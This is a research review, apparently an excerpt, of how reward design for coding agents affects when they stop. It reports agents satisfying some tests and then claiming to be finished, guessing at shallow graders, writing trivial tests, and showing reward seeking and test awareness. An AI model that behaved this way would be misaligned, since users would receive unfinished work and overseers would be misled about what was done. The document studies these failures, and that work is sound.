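The shop task was still too hard for the model. None of its 96 runs on 12 versions passed, the same result as before training. In eight runs after training, the model made three different stopping mistakes, and all eight runs would score 0 under a binary reward.

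A progress reward can easily encourage an agent to run on. In another comparison, Hu and colleagues rewarded the agent on every turn for all the progress it had made so far, instead of only for new progress. A turn that achieved nothing could still earn a high reward. Runs became longer, and the agent more often ran out of context before submitting.

### Faulty checks and the habits they may teach

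A more detailed reward can't correct a verifier that checks the wrong thing. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, August 2026) examined TMax, a public collection of more than 14,000 training environments. GPT-5.4 read each environment's instruction, sandbox definition and verifier, without running the task, and found at least one fault in over 60% of the environments. The most common fault was a weak verifier, found in 40% of all the environments.

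The examples below paraphrase the audit, while the last column is an inference about what training on such a task would reward:

| Fault | Example | Habit it could teach |
|---|---|---|
| Weak verifier | The task asks for a script that builds a report, but the tests only look for certain lines in the report and never run the script | Stopping when the output looks right |
| Tests contradict the instruction | The instruction gives a full network address, but the tests reject the setting if it includes the full address | Guessing what the tests want |
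| Something is missing from the sandbox | The tests need a reference program that the setup never installs | With partial credit, settling for the checks that can pass |
| The answer is visible | A file of correct results sits in the agent's folder | Looking for answers instead of doing the work |
| The instruction is ambiguous | Two readings are reasonable, but the tests accept only one | Guessing what the tests want |
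| The task is trivial | The agent only has to copy a file | Finishing after a turn or two |

A seventh category covers other defects, such as tests that crash.

Yao and colleagues checked these judgements by having Claude Opus 4.8 review 120 of the environments without seeing the earlier labels. It agreed that 94 of the 105 environments labelled faulty had a fault, but that only 6 of the 15 labelled clean were clean. The true share of faulty environments may therefore be higher than GPT-5.4's estimate. The two models named the same main fault in only 22.5% of the sample, so the breakdown by type is much less reliable than the finding that faults are common.

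Yao and colleagues kept about 3,500 environments that passed the audit and that GPT-5.4 could solve within two attempts. They trained models of four sizes on this smaller set and compared them with TMax's own models, which were trained on the full collection. Training on the smaller set produced an average gain about twice as large on a lighter version of Terminal-Bench and 30% larger on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Better checks may explain this, but filtering also removed the hardest tasks, which would have produced many groups of attempts that all scored zero.

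The researchers also tested whether extra rewards could change particular habits. Checking work before finishing and avoiding repetition were the two habits that best predicted success. Rewarding agents for checking their work before finishing made them do so more often but did not improve their scores. This fits the earlier evidence on rechecking.

Penalising repetition worked better. The training program compared each command and its output with those from earlier turns, and lowered the turn's advantage if both were more than 80% alike. An agent could therefore rerun a test after an edit without penalty if the output changed, but would lose reward each time it repeated a failed installation. Agents trained this way repeated themselves less and scored higher on average than those trained only on the final result. This is the clearest evidence from the three projects that changing the reward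 can reduce loops.

### When partial credit led to shorter runs

An earlier experiment by Yao and colleagues is the most direct evidence that training can make agents stop too soon. They used a different collection, TermiGen, and the reward was half the share of tests passed, plus 0.5 if every test passed. The model had first learned from about 13,600 example runs covering a narrow range of skills.

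During reinforcement learning, the reward and the scores on similar tasks rose, but scores on outside benchmarks fell and the agent's output became shorter. After reading the runs, Yao and colleagues concluded that the agent had mainly learned to satisfy some of the tests and then claim to be finished.

The bonus for a full pass should have discouraged this, but an agent that almost never completes a task almost never receives the bonus. Below a certain chance of success, stopping with partial credit earns more reward on average. A second experiment supports this explanation. When the model started from 78,000 more varied example runs, the same kind of training improved its benchmark scores, whether the reward was binary or partial. A more capable starting model would have had a better chance of finishing the tasks.

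The experiment doesn't isolate partial credit as the cause. Yao and colleagues later audited TermiGen and found that only about 10% of its environments were clean and about half had weak verifiers, so some of the short runs may have passed every test without doing the job. The better starting model had also learned from more varied examples and nearly six times as many of them. The number of runs that ended early before and after training was not reported.

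### Stopping at a guessed test

Another explanation is that agents learn to work only as hard as they expect the grader to require. Fu describes this in *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, based on experience training and evaluating large coding agents. The agent reasons about which tests the evaluation will probably run, writes a couple of easy ones, and ends the run as soon as they pass. For the log script, it might guess that the tests use only ordinary logs and stop without trying a compressed one.

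The agent in this account does not tamper with tests or copy in expected answers, so monitors that look for cheating would not catch it. Fu says the problem tends to get worse as models become larger and more capable, and that forcing the agent to continue or training it on better examples helps a lot. These are Fu's personal observations, reported without counts.

In Fu's explanation, the model suspects that something will grade its work, guesses what the grader will check, assumes the check is shallow, and treats passing it as the end of the task. Fu supports the first two steps with measurements by AI companies, but none of those measurements covers when agents stop.

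Fu quotes OpenAI and Apollo Research, who define "reward seeking" as a model's tendency to act on what it believes its grader rewards. They distinguish this from exploiting a loophole, since a model can try to please a grader without cheating. In a reinforcement-learning run aimed only at capability, with no safety training, they found that later versions of the model more often did what they thought the grader wanted, even against the user's wishes. The model's honesty on one test also came to depend more on what it believed the grader rewarded. This is evidence that training can increase reward seeking, but not that reward seeking makes agents finish early.

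Fu cites another OpenAI result that fits the explanation less well. In a similar training run, the share of responses in which the model said it might be in a test rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests but stayed at zero on capability tests. Fu's explanation requires the model to suspect a grader during coding tasks, which are usually capability tests. As Fu points out, a model can suspect this without writing it down, but these figures can't show that it does.

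Fu quotes Anthropic's model card for Claude Haiku 4.5, which uses the term "agentic laziness" for agents that stop too early, give incomplete answers or cut corners. In the quoted passage, the term describes this behaviour but doesn't explain it. It would apply equally to an agent that gives up on a failed installation and to one that has guessed at a shallow test.

Fu also mentions a DeepMind experiment in which an agent learned to write a test that checked only an empty list, and then a program that handled only that case. Such behaviour makes sense if the agent's own tests determine its reward, but if hidden tests determine it, the same strategy earns nothing unless those tests are easy too.

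### Simpler explanations

If the audit of TMax is right, hidden tests are often easy. A model trained on many tasks with easy tests could learn that work which passes one simple test usually earns the reward. It would then stop early out of habit, without any belief about a grader. Fu's agents wrote about the likely tests in their reasoning, which suggests that more than habit was involved in those runs. But without counts, it is unclear how many early stops begin with such reasoning.

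Training tasks may also be too short to teach persistence. Hu and colleagues timed Gemini 3.6 Flash on five earlier task collections and found that its median run took between half a minute and two minutes. On Tev, the median was more than 12 minutes. An agent trained only on half-minute tasks has little experience of work that is still incomplete after the first success. But short training runs don't always lead to short runs later. T1's training runs averaged about 21 turns, and the trained model then used more than four times as many on a benchmark.

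Length penalties could also cause early stops, but none of the three projects shows this happening. In T1's smaller experiments, runs kept getting longer even with a length penalty.

Partial credit made runs longer in T1 but shorter in the early experiment by Yao and colleagues, even though Yao's reward had a bonus for finishing and T1's did not. This may be because T1 started from a much stronger model, which could often pass another check if it kept working. If a model can seldom do that, it may earn the most reward by passing the easy checks and stopping.
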